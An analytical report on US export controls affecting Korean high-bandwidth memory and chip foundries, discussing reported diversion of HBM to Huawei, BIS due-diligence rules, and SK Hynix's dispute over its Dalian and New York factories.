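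TechRadar's reading seems better for a processor that nobody intends to use. But the exporter classifies the chip first, and BIS must then show what it was really for. If the seller knows that Huawei is the final customer, the sale needs a licence whatever the classification.

BIS's temporary general licence for some uses of HBM is due to expire on 31 December 2026. Its expiry will not end the exclusion for finished chips, because that exclusion is part of BIS's definition of controlled HBM.

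### The Taiwanese trade of 2025

SemiAnalysis alleged in April 2025 that CoAsia Electronics, which it described as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that helps others design chips. By its account, the packaging firm SPIL joined the memory to a cheap logic die, and Faraday shipped the result to China, where buyers could recover the memory. The HBM2E would have needed a licence if sold on its own.

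SemiAnalysis's main published evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which rose steeply just after the controls took effect. The timing is suggestive, but a distributor's revenue can rise for other reasons, and revenue figures do not show where the memory went.

Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, TechRadar reports. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that it was impossible to recover HBM from a package in this way. People in the trade have since told reporters that Chinese workshops do this, although they ruin many stacks. Wang's general claim is therefore probably wrong, but that does not show what happened to Faraday's chips.

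Faraday's denial that it broke the rules fits SemiAnalysis's original account that the exports were technically legal. But five months after that account, Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, called the chips "non-functional". Whether the exports were lawful could depend on whether the logic dies worked, because a chip that does not work can hardly have processing as its dominant function.

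By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed the trade had stopped, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed it, though they said HBM smuggling might continue from other sources. AI Frontiers repeated their judgement in February 2026 but thought similar diversion was likely because Chinese buyers wanted the memory so much. The revenue figures could show at most that these companies had stopped.

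### The Korean trade of 2026

In November 2026 The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar trade in memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. As Stan summarises it, packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia packaged the memory with processors too weak for data centres. Much of the memory went to Huawei customers, some of whom the company had asked to find their own HBM for the accelerators they were ordering.

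This trade included HBM3E, which has up to 2.7 times the bandwidth of the HBM2E in the Taiwanese case. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's stockpile was mostly HBM2E, which does not suit its newer 950DT accelerator. A smuggled HBM3E stack can therefore be worth more to Huawei than another HBM2E stack.

서 (2026) calculates in *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* that the six to eight stacks an accelerator usually needs would cost $24,000 to $32,000 at the Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000 a stack.

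At that price, a dealer can afford to ruin a lot of memory. Suppose a stack, its share of the processor and the packaging together cost $1,000. The dealer breaks even if one stack in four survives. If half survive, the average profit is

0.5 × $4,000 − $1,000 = $1,000 per stack.

Only a penalty of more than $10,000 per stack would then deter a dealer who expects a one-in-ten chance of punishment. For 10,000 stacks that is more than $100 million, which a small trading company could not pay. Fines alone are therefore unlikely to stop such dealers, though the prospect of prison might.

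One dealer quoted by 서 seems to fear getting caught. He had been ordering memory from Korea but planned to sell most of his stake in his company next year, because competitors were using the same route and he expected Korea and the United States to tighten enforcement. Another, a broker in his twenties, did not consider himself a smuggler and said he was serving his country. Penalties may have less effect on someone who thinks that way, particularly if he never leaves China.

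The evidence for the 2026 trade comes largely from anonymous dealers, who may exaggerate. TechRadar points out that the account includes no shipment volumes, seizures or company names, and The Information itself says the extent of the smuggling is unclear.

Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs and found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, along with an older generation of HBM. This doesn't prove a continuing leak, because Huawei could have got that memory before the ban. Korean HBM made after December 2024 would be much stronger evidence.

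### Responses from the chipmakers and Washington

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules. SK Hynix said it follows both American and Korean law and has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements can be true even if Huawei's customers are buying their memory, because the companies are describing their own sales and the reported diversion happened after those sales.

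That may not protect them from an investigation. 서 recalls that the US government investigated TSMC in 2024 after its dies turned up in a Huawei product, and then ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. According to The Information, Samsung and SK Hynix could come under similar scrutiny if their memory keeps appearing in Chinese accelerators.

Washington's recent measures have mostly concerned AI chips rather than memory. According to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026), BIS clarified in May 2026 that its licence rules apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. The clarification helps restrict powerful Nvidia chips bought abroad, but not processors too weak to need a licence. The November control on data centres leaves out HBM, and the Supermicro prosecution concerns servers.

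AI Frontiers urged BIS in February to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly supplied Chinese buyers with HBM in lightly assembled packages. Investigators would need records from companies in Taiwan or South Korea, so they would probably need help from those governments.

### How much memory is leaking?

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei gained about 1.5 million smuggled stacks in 2025 and about 400,000 in 2026. With packaging losses of 20%, the calculation is

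2025: 150,000 accelerators × 8 stacks ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million,

2026: 80,000 accelerators × 4 stacks ÷ 0.8 = 400,000.

The total is 1.9 million stacks in two years, just over a quarter of what Samsung shipped in December 2024, though Epoch's revenue-based estimate is speculative.

The figure for 2025 may also count some memory twice. Epoch starts from Patel and colleagues' total of 13 million foreign stacks and adds the memory smuggled in 2025. That total includes stacks Samsung shipped directly, as well as stacks that came from other suppliers or by other methods of shipment. If it already includes the Taiwanese shipments, Epoch has counted them twice. It is hard to tell, because SemiAnalysis gave the same total in April 2025 and said then that China had acquired all of it before the ban.

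The rising price of smuggled memory suggests that demand has grown faster than the leak, but it cannot show how large the leak is.

Even 400,000 stacks would be hard to notice in the memory makers' total sales, since Nvidia's chips for 2026 alone need more than a hundred times as many. The stacks would be much easier to notice in individual customers' orders. If ten companies each bought 40,000 stacks, every order would be enough for 5,000 eight-stack accelerators, which would be odd for a company with no data-centre demand for its processors.

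### Who makes Huawei's own memory?

In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next accelerators would use its own HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* reports that this memory would first appear in the 950PR and have a bandwidth of up to 1.6 TB/s. Huawei might have designed the memory without manufacturing it, and outsiders still disagree about who makes it.

AI Frontiers suggested that the main manufacturer might be China's CXMT or Huawei itself, working with partners. Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC, another Chinese chipmaker, to supply HBM for the 950DT, and thinks CXMT could also supply the 950PR's slower memory.

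Huawei is gradually replacing Korean suppliers if Chinese factories make the DRAM dies in its own-brand memory, but if the dies are Korean, restricted memory is also reaching China under Huawei's name. Reports that Chinese HBM production is still small do not show that the dies are Korean. Taking apart a 950DT, as TechInsights did with the 910C, could show where they were made.

### Counting memory in a finished chip

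The most direct remedy is to count memory when classifying finished chips. BIS already does so when it reviews licence applications for chips such as the H200, but its bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s is far too high to catch smuggled memory. Five HBM3E stacks at their maximum rating provide only 6,270 GB/s.

A bandwidth limit low enough to catch a single HBM2E stack, at 461 GB/s, would also cover many lawful products. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming card, has 960 GB/s of ordinary graphics memory. BIS could exempt such cards by counting only HBM, but the limit would still cover Intel's Xeon Max, a server processor for scientific computing, and AMD's Versal HBM, a programmable chip used in network equipment. It would also cover some older consumer products, such as AMD's Fiji, the first chip to use HBM, which was mainly for video games.

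BIS could instead compare a chip's memory bandwidth with its total processing performance (TPP). The H100 has 3,350 GB/s of bandwidth and a TPP of about 15,800, a ratio of 0.2. The H20, which has a slower processor, has a ratio of about 1.7. A processor with a TPP of 100 and one HBM3E stack would have a ratio of 12.5. A limit of 5 would restrict that weak processor and leave both Nvidia chips to the existing rules.

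This test would be harder on makers of chips that move a lot of data without doing much arithmetic, such as some network and storage processors. They would have to apply for licences to sell to China or design around the limit. Smugglers could also try to design around it by using better processors. Those would cost more, and a fast enough processor would be covered by the existing performance limits.

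The least disruptive option may be for BIS to clarify what "dominant function" means. It could state that a package does not qualify for the exclusion if its processor has no realistic use or if its memory is easy to remove. This would hardly affect established products, because their makers can show who buys them and why. A start-up with a new kind of processor and no customers yet would find that harder to show.

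### Rewards for whistleblowers

AI Frontiers proposes rewards, paid out of penalties, that could bring in evidence from employees of chip design and packaging firms. These employees may well know that a processor has no real customers, which an outsider would struggle to establish from trade records.

But if a shipment is legal, there is no penalty and so no reward. If SemiAnalysis was right that the Taiwanese exports were technically allowed, an employee who reported them would have received nothing. BIS would first have to settle how the exclusion applies. The reward may also be too small when the guilty company is small, because the company may have little money to pay a fine.

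The government can also get useful information without paying for it. SemiAnalysis disclosed the Taiwanese trade privately in late January 2025, less than two months after BIS issued the HBM rule. More tips will help only if BIS has the staff to follow up on them.

Rewards would not restrict any product directly, but they would burden companies that have to answer mistaken or malicious reports. Makers of unusual chips with a lot of HBM would probably face more such reports than makers of well-known accelerators.

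### Warning signs for packagers and memory makers

Packaging firms handle both the memory and the processor, so they are well placed to notice when the two do not belong together. AI Frontiers recommends that BIS warn them, along with chipmakers and other suppliers, about orders for HBM packaged for easy removal. BIS has issued similar warnings before. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes BIS guidance on common diversion tactics, with specific warning signs for data centres and cloud providers.

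The stack counts that BIS requires under the exception for older memory would not detect this kind of diversion. BIS (2024) wants any report of missing stacks to give the packaging site, the chip's designer and the end use. But in the trade that SemiAnalysis and The Information describe, the stacks leave the packaging plant inside finished chips, so the count could match even if a buyer later removed every stack.

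A more useful warning sign would be a large order for expensive memory to be packaged with a processor that has no obvious market. A packaging firm that ignored it would find it harder to claim later it knew nothing. But lawful prototypes, university projects and small production runs can look just as strange, so their designers would face more questions and delays. A dishonest packager could ignore the warning, although the memory maker might still notice the order.

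In EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap*, Bong Young-shik of Yonsei University in Seoul says American officials are also discussing whether to make semiconductor companies responsible for illegal exports under rules modelled on banking law. Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Bong was talking about Nvidia chips, but the idea suits HBM better, because only three companies would have to do the same for first sales of HBM, and they could ask each chip designer who was buying its processors.

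Making Samsung and SK Hynix liable for what their customers' buyers do with HBM would hurt small, legitimate chip designers most. While memory is scarce, both companies can easily sell their HBM to large customers they already know, so they might refuse a small customer's order rather than spend time investigating it.

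## Do Korea's logic foundries and packaging firms matter as well?

Korea's logic foundry and packaging firms matter less than its memory makers, because TSMC does most of the same work in Taiwan. But Samsung is one of the few companies outside China that can make an advanced logic die, so Chinese designers could turn to it if a ban applied only to TSMC. Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries and packaging firms to treat most modern logic chips as restricted until someone shows otherwise. In November 2026, it removed the usual ways for Chinese designers to show that their chips aren't restricted, and Samsung reportedly stopped some shipments to China.

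### Samsung's foundry and its Chinese customers

In 2025 TSMC earned roughly 70% of the world's foundry revenue and Samsung roughly 7%. Those shares cover both old and new processes, and TSMC's lead in AI chips is probably wider, since it makes the dies for both Nvidia and AMD. But Samsung has advanced technology too, and Tesla agreed in 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips from it.

Samsung's best-known Chinese AI customer is the internet company Baidu. In 2019 Samsung announced that it would make Baidu's first Kunlun accelerator on its 14-nanometre (nm) process and package it with HBM. (Such figures are now mostly names for manufacturing generations, and a smaller number means a newer process.) Kunlun could do 260 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,080, less than half the main American limit of 4,800. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC,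 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung's current Chinese customers include Baidu's Kunlun unit and ByteDance.

### How Huawei got its dies from TSMC

Even a dominant foundry may not know who its real customer is. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary, despite the American ban of 2020. According to Nover's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*, TSMC told the Commerce Department in late 2024 that it had found its own chips inside a Huawei processor. TSMC then cut off Sophgo, the Chinese design company that had ordered the chips. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

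At about 80 dies to a wafer, 2.9 million dies take at least 36,000 wafers. A little-known designer that orders so many large dies ought to attract questions, regardless of its paperwork. TSMC also had the design, which a foundry needs to make a die. But a foundry may not be allowed to study what it is making, and it is hard to tell from a design file how fast the finished chip will be.

Commerce reacted with a letter to TSMC, which covered AI chips made at 7 nm or below for Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024). TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Halt 7nm and Below Chip Shipments* (2024) relayed a Chinese report that TSMC had notified all its AI customers in China by email. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and Samsung could make 7 nm chips too, so BIS needed a general rule to cover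 every foundry.

### Presumed restricted

BIS issued that rule two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the agency no longer trusted what designers told their foundries. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but had since found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A designer could also order a die that looked harmless and have a packaging firm combine it with others into a much faster chip.

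So BIS chose the manufacturing process and the number of transistors in the finished package, both of which are easier to check than performance. The foundry always knows the process, and it can work out the transistor count with the packaging firm.

The rule presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, sets out the three ways to overcome the presumption:

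- The designer has approved or authorised status with the US government.
- The foundry itself verifies that the finished chip has fewer transistors than the threshold, normally 30 billion.
- A packaging firm on BIS's approved list packages the chip and verifies the same thing.

Two Nvidia chips show why 30 billion transistors is a reasonable threshold. The V100 of 2017 has 21.1 billion transistors and a TPP of about 2,000. The A100 of 2020 has 54.2 billion and a TPP of about 5,000, just over the main limit.

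The Huawei dies would probably have failed the new test after passing the old one. If they were about 665 mm², like the dies SMIC makes for the 910C, and as dense as the A100, which TSMC also made at 7 nm, then each had

665 × 54.2 ÷ 826 ≈ 44 billion transistors,

where 826 mm² is the area of the A100. That is below the old warning level of 50 billion and well above 30 billion. Huawei puts two such dies in each 910C, for a total of about 87 billion, but a foundry that does not do the packaging sees only one at a time.

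A single die made at 16 or 14 nm can hardly reach the threshold of 30 billion transistors. The V100, made on a refined version of TSMC's 16 nm process, is close to the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A chip of that generation needs at least two big dies to pass the threshold, so for older processes the important check is on the package.

The transistor count has a weakness, though, because it applies to each package separately. Two chips with 29 billion transistors each have more in total than one A100, so a Chinese designer could have ordered more, smaller chips and linked them in a server. Each chip would pass, although the linked chips would perform worse than a single large chip because links between packages are slower than those inside one.

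### Korea's approved packaging firms

Six of the 24 packaging firms on BIS's approved list are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Taiwan has more, including TSMC and ASE, the world's largest packaging firm. Amkor, an American company on the list, also has large factories in Korea.

Korean companies make up a quarter of the listed firms but a smaller share of the capacity to package AI accelerators, which TSMC dominates. Doosan Tesna mainly tests chips, and Steco specialises in display driver chips. The Korean firms matter mostly because BIS accepts their word about how many transistors a package contains. A false count from a small firm could allow a restricted chip to be exported just as easily as a false count from TSMC.

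BIS vetted the firms before listing them, using its own information and public records. The transistor count does not stop HBM from leaving a packaging plant alongside a weak processor, because such a processor has far fewer than 30 billion transistors.

BIS's original list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the big American cloud companies, but none are Korean. Korean designers can instead qualify as "authorised", a status the 2025 rule gave to companies from Taiwan and a group of friendly countries if they had no Chinese parent. Under the rule, they would also have to apply for approval after April 2026.

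Authorised designers must give their foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter, along with the number of chips sold. The foundry also fills in a vetting form that asks, for example, whether a shipping agent is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. BIS says it makes foundries do the reporting because there are few capable ones, and they can check the much larger number of designers and packaging firms they deal with. This is the argument for policing a few producers, and BIS's rules apply it more fully to logic chips than to memory.

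### What BIS closed in November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese designer could have an advanced chip made abroad if the foundry or an approved packaging firm verified the transistor count. BIS removed both routes for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the change depends on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. The change also applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

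| Designer | Ways to overcome the presumption before | Ways since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On BIS's approved list | Approved status | Approved status |
| Korean or Taiwanese, with no Chinese parent | Authorised status, or either transistor count | Authorised status, or either transistor count |
| Based in or owned from the five added countries | Approved status, or either transistor count | Approved status only |
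| Based in or owned from China | Either transistor count | None, so it needs a licence |

The last two rows differ because the 2025 rule lets a Singaporean designer apply for approved status but bars any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

이 says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that order AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries and divide up the transistors to stay under the threshold. The burden falls on small, legitimate designers in those countries, who had relied on the transistor count because they lacked approved status. Korean foundries and packaging firms could also lose their orders.

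Sophgo would now need a licence for any advanced die, whatever it said about the die's performance. A front company in Taiwan, Japan or Korea with hidden Chinese owners is harder to deal with, because it looks like an authorised designer until someone discovers who owns it.

### Suspended shipments

The Financial Times reported on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, that Samsung and TSMC had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. According to 박, both companies told those customers they would wait for American licences. The pause did not cover every chip, and nobody has confirmed how large it was at Samsung.

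The evidence about TSMC is stronger. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the company's instructions. TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a licence. It generally limits those customers to 28 and 40 nm chips without HBM or advanced packaging. It has also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States.

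A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7 nm process until the new rule, two years after Commerce's letter to TSMC. They may have used the transistor count to qualify, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

The new rule also affects many chips that aren't made for AI. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes at 3 nm, has 19 billion transistors, few enough to pass the old transistor-count test, but that test no longer helps Xiaomi because it is a Chinese company. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, says that chips for televisions and cars are also at risk because many are still made at 16 or 14 nm. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license phone chips, but that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production.

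InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC is also holding back some orders from designers outside China while it checks them. TSMC has already faced a $1 billion fine, so it has good reason to delay a doubtful order, even if most such orders turn out to be lawful.

### A custom die and a standard stack

A logic die is easier to trace than a memory stack because it is made for one customer. The foundry makes a separate set of masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuits, for each design, and nobody else can order chips made with them. When a TSMC die turned up in a Huawei processor, TSMC could match it to Sophgo's order. HBM follows common industry standards, so stacks of the same type can go to Nvidia, AMD or a Taiwanese start-up. The Korean parts inside Huawei's 910C showed who had made them but not who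 had bought them from the manufacturers. A manufacturer might be able to use production codes on a stack to identify the first buyer, but not anyone who bought it later.

Logic dies and HBM also differ in when diversion can start. An Ascend die is of little use to anyone but Huawei, so whoever orders it must be acting for Huawei from the beginning. A foundry that properly checks the chip designers it serves can therefore catch the scheme before it makes the first wafer. With HBM, the first buyer may be honest and sell its surplus only a year later.

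Losing a supplier is more serious for logic than for memory. A chip designer that loses its foundry has to adapt its design to another company's process and pay for new masks, which commonly takes a year or more. A company that loses its HBM supplier can buy the same kind of stack from a reseller and use it in the same accelerator, if it can pay the price. A stockpile can postpone the loss of a foundry, though, as Huawei's TSMC dies did.

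HBM is becoming a little more like logic. Samsung makes the base die of its HBM4 in its own foundry at 4 nm, while SK Hynix gets its base dies from TSMC, and both companies plan to offer HBM with custom base dies for particular customers. A stack with a custom base die would be easier to trace and harder to resell. But customers with ordinary needs will probably keep buying standard stacks, which cost less to design and can be supplied by more than one manufacturer.

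BIS could also apply the list of approved chip designers to memory. It could presume that an HBM order is for a restricted buyer unless it comes from an approved or authorised designer, even when the stacks are going to Malaysia or Taiwan. Most sales would go through as before, because the approved list already includes Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google, which together buy a large part of the world's HBM. The presumption would stop an unknown trading company from ordering stacks directly, but an authorised Taiwanese designer could still order more memory than its own chips need.

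## What can Washington and the Korean chipmakers withhold from each other?

Washington can withhold chipmaking tools from the Korean companies' factories in China, and in 2026 it withheld enough to stop SK Hynix from expanding a factory there. It could also cut off the supply of tools to their factories in Korea, but American AI companies would then lose most of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung can withhold investment in the United States, as SK Hynix did in December 2026, and help with enforcement beyond what the law requires. They could hardly withhold HBM itself, because the American companies that need it are among their best customers.

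### The Korean factories in China

Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a factory it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020 for $9 billion, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The Dalian factory supplies Solidigm, SK Hynix's California-based subsidiary, which sells solid-state drives to data centres.

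Industry estimates from recent years put Xi'an at about 40% of Samsung's NAND output, Wuxi at about 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM output, and Dalian at between a fifth and a third of SK Hynix's NAND. Multiplying these by each company's share of world revenue in the third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much memory comes from the three factories:

- Xi'an: 0.40 × 28% ≈ 11% of the world's NAND
- Dalian: 0.25 × 19% ≈ 5% of the world's NAND
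- Wuxi: 0.40 × 28.7% ≈ 11% of the world's DRAM

The Wuxi figure is probably too high, because SK Hynix's DRAM revenue includes HBM, most of which it seems to make in Korea. Still, closing the three factories would raise memory prices everywhere. It would affect the supply of HBM much less, so Washington can put pressure on the factories without stopping Nvidia's production.

### American permission since 2022

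In October 2022 the United States restricted the export of "any U.S. tools or components" to factories in China that could make advanced chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) put it in a public briefing. The rule covered foreign-owned factories as well as Chinese ones. Asia Times reported that, for memory, "advanced" meant DRAM at 18 nanometres or below and NAND with 128 layers or more.

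Within days, both Korean companies had one-year waivers, according to *US suspends export control of Samsung, SK in China for 1 year* (Baek, 2022). KED Global, a Korean business news site, attributed the decision to the harm the curbs would likely do to the US chip industry.

SK Hynix's waiver was unclear about whether the company could upgrade its production or only continue it, and this mattered four years later. In a statement carried by TechPowerUp's *SK hynix to Maintain Current Production at Global Fabs* (2022), the company said a BIS letter let it "maintain current production" for a year. It also said it had approval for equipment to develop DRAM, and developing DRAM normally means moving to a newer generation.

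In October 2023 BIS replaced the waivers with a standing permission under a broad form of validated end-user status. Both companies already had a narrower version, SK Hynix for its Wuxi plant since 2010 and Samsung for its Xi'an plant since 2013. The new entries in the Federal Register (2023) let the Wuxi plant receive anything under American jurisdiction that it needed to develop or produce DRAM, and the Xi'an plant anything it needed for NAND. The entries excluded extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so the Wuxi plant could not make the newest DRAM by itself.

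According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), the status required companies to use the goods only for civilian purposes, get American approval of their customers, and accept regular reporting and reviews. This gave Washington information about the factories' customers that it could not easily have found by itself.

On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was ending the arrangement. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), it called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and pointed out that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. BIS intended to license what the factories needed to keep operating, but not to let them expand capacity or upgrade their technology.

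The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s formal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed all three factories from the list on 31 December 2025. Dalian was still listed under Intel's name, although Export Compliance Daily (2025) notes that SK Hynix had completed the purchase earlier that year. BIS expected 1,000 extra licence applications a year and allowed 29.7 minutes for each, or 495 hours in total. This estimate covers filling in the forms but not waiting for an answer or negotiating over it, which turned out to be the bigger burden.

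Samsung and SK Hynix received licences for 2026 the day before their old status ended, according to *US clears Samsung, SK Hynix chip tool shipments to China for 2026* (Reuters, 2025). TSMC also received a licence for its factory in Nanjing. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) quotes a TSMC statement that its suppliers would not need individual licences. If the Korean licences work the same way, they made most of the 1,000 applications unnecessary.

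The licences are much less secure than the old status, though, because they limit quantities, exclude upgrades and expansion, and expire after a year. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, reported in early November that negotiations over the 2027 permits were continuing. Until a decision comes, the companies cannot be sure which American parts they can bring into their Chinese factories in January. Another late decision would not be alarming in itself, since the last licences came on 30 December.

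### Tools, parts and engineers

Washington can choose how much pressure to put on a factory. If it refuses tools for expansion, the factory runs as before. If it refuses upgrades, the factory also keeps running but falls behind its rivals. NAND makers cut costs largely by stacking more layers of memory cells on each die, which takes new equipment. Suppose rivals cut their cost per bit by 15% a year and a frozen factory cannot. Its cost relative to theirs after *n* years is

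1 ÷ 0.85ⁿ,

which is 1.63 after three years. A factory with costs 63% above its rivals' might still be profitable in a shortage like that of 2026, but it would be among the first to lose money when prices fell.

Refusing spare parts and engineers' visits works faster, because production lines constantly wear out components. The quantity limits in the annual licences strengthen this threat by making it harder for a company to stockpile parts. The rush to ship HBM in December 2024 gave BIS good reason to worry about stockpiling.

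The harshest step would be to put SK Hynix or Samsung on the Entity List and also cut off its factories in Korea, which rely on the same American toolmakers.

### What a severe penalty would cost the United States

Suppose SK Hynix supplies half of Nvidia's HBM, in line with its share of the world market, and that Nvidia has no spare stock. On Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output in 2026, a month without SK Hynix's memory would cost

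23 million ÷ 12 × 0.5 ≈ 0.96 million H100-equivalents.

That is more than Huawei's output for the whole year, which Epoch estimates at 0.88 million. Samsung and Micron could not quickly make up the difference while HBM is in short supply everywhere.

American dependence on Korean memory also weakens deterrence. In the test *p* × *F* > *G*, *F* is the largest penalty Washington would actually impose, even if the law allows a larger one. If Washington would not put the Korean companies on the Entity List, they might expect something like the $1 billion fine TSMC faced, which is less than their combined weekly HBM revenue of about $1.25 billion.

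Washington can use the chipmakers' factories in China to impose a penalty that is harsher than a fine but not disastrous. Freezing Samsung's factory in Xi'an or SK Hynix's in Dalian for several years would probably hurt the company more than a $1 billion fine, and it would leave the supply of HBM almost unchanged.

The Korean companies can't easily use American dependence on their chips to threaten Washington. If SK Hynix stopped supplying Nvidia, it would break long-term contracts, lose business to Samsung and Micron, and give Washington a reason to impose the penalties it now avoids. The dependence protects SK Hynix from the worst punishment but doesn't help it win concessions.

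### Dalian in exchange for New York

SK Hynix tried to bargain with investment instead. Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, and possibly $100 billion over time. *SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod* (Chen, 2026) relayed a report in late October 2026 that the company had tied the project to American approval of equipment for China.

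SK Hynix argued that Dalian would produce more NAND, and more advanced NAND, and that the revenue would help pay for New York. Other sources of money had become less certain. On 23 October the company suspended a plan to list Solidigm on the stock market, and it also had large investments to make in Korea. But as Nam notes, it was earning record profits, and it had pledged to return $75 billion to shareholders. It could probably have paid for New York without Dalian, so the condition looks at least partly like a bargaining position.

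AsiaOne reports that Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. At a meeting that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, seemed excited about the New York factories and eager to find a solution. The department then helped the company write several versions of its licence applications. But in late October, Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to China for upgrades or expansion. The Treasury, which would have had to waive restrictions on outbound investment, was waiting to see what Commerce did. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, said nothing would go forward "without a green light from the White House".

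The two sides also disagreed about what counts as expansion. SK Hynix had built a second cleanroom in Dalian in 2023 and left it empty. According to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), the company argued that putting tools into existing space would not add capacity. That is hard to accept if capacity means the number of wafers a factory can process, since an empty cleanroom processes none. SK Hynix can argue more convincingly that Washington's later change of policy was unfair, because the company built the cleanroom while Washington was exempting Korean factories in China from the equipment controls.

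Commerce never formally refused the licence, but it was still pending on 4 December, when Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm had given up the New York plan. A spokesperson for the state's governor regretted that the Trump administration "could not clear a path" for the investment.

Delay probably had much the same effect as a refusal. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) quotes Anthony Picente, the executive of the county where Solidigm would have built the factory, as saying that the company still needed licences and that a federal tax credit expires at the end of the year. The credit covers 35% of qualifying investment, so it could have been worth up to about $16 billion on a $45 billion project.

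Apart from the licence, a slowdown in the NAND market contributed to the decision, according to one of Reuters' sources. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. The controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed had also increased scrutiny of China's access to American technology, which made it a bad time to ask for an exception.

The dispute is therefore a poor test of SK Hynix's bargaining power. A factory is easiest to cancel when it has become less attractive, but then the company might have cancelled it anyway, and Washington has less reason to make a concession to save it. A threat to cancel would mean more during a NAND boom, when SK Hynix would lose something by following through. Solidigm says it is still considering sites worldwide, so it could make the offer again.

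### How the companies are hedging

Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported in August that Samsung and SK Hynix were meanwhile spending more on equipment for their existing Chinese NAND plants through 2027, although they were less sure of getting Western tools in future. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading Chinese factories* relayed a Reuters report that the companies wanted to make more advanced chips for AI data centres and hold off Chinese competitors.

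It's unclear how this fits with BIS's policy of licensing no upgrades. The companies may be installing machines that arrived before the end of 2025, or buying tools that need no American licence. BIS may also be interpreting "upgrade" less strictly than its announcement suggested. Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026) reports that Samsung told Reuters it was modernising its plant in close contact with Washington. If so, American officials know about the work and have at least tolerated some of it. Kessler's position on Dalian would then be stricter than the officials' position on existing production lines.

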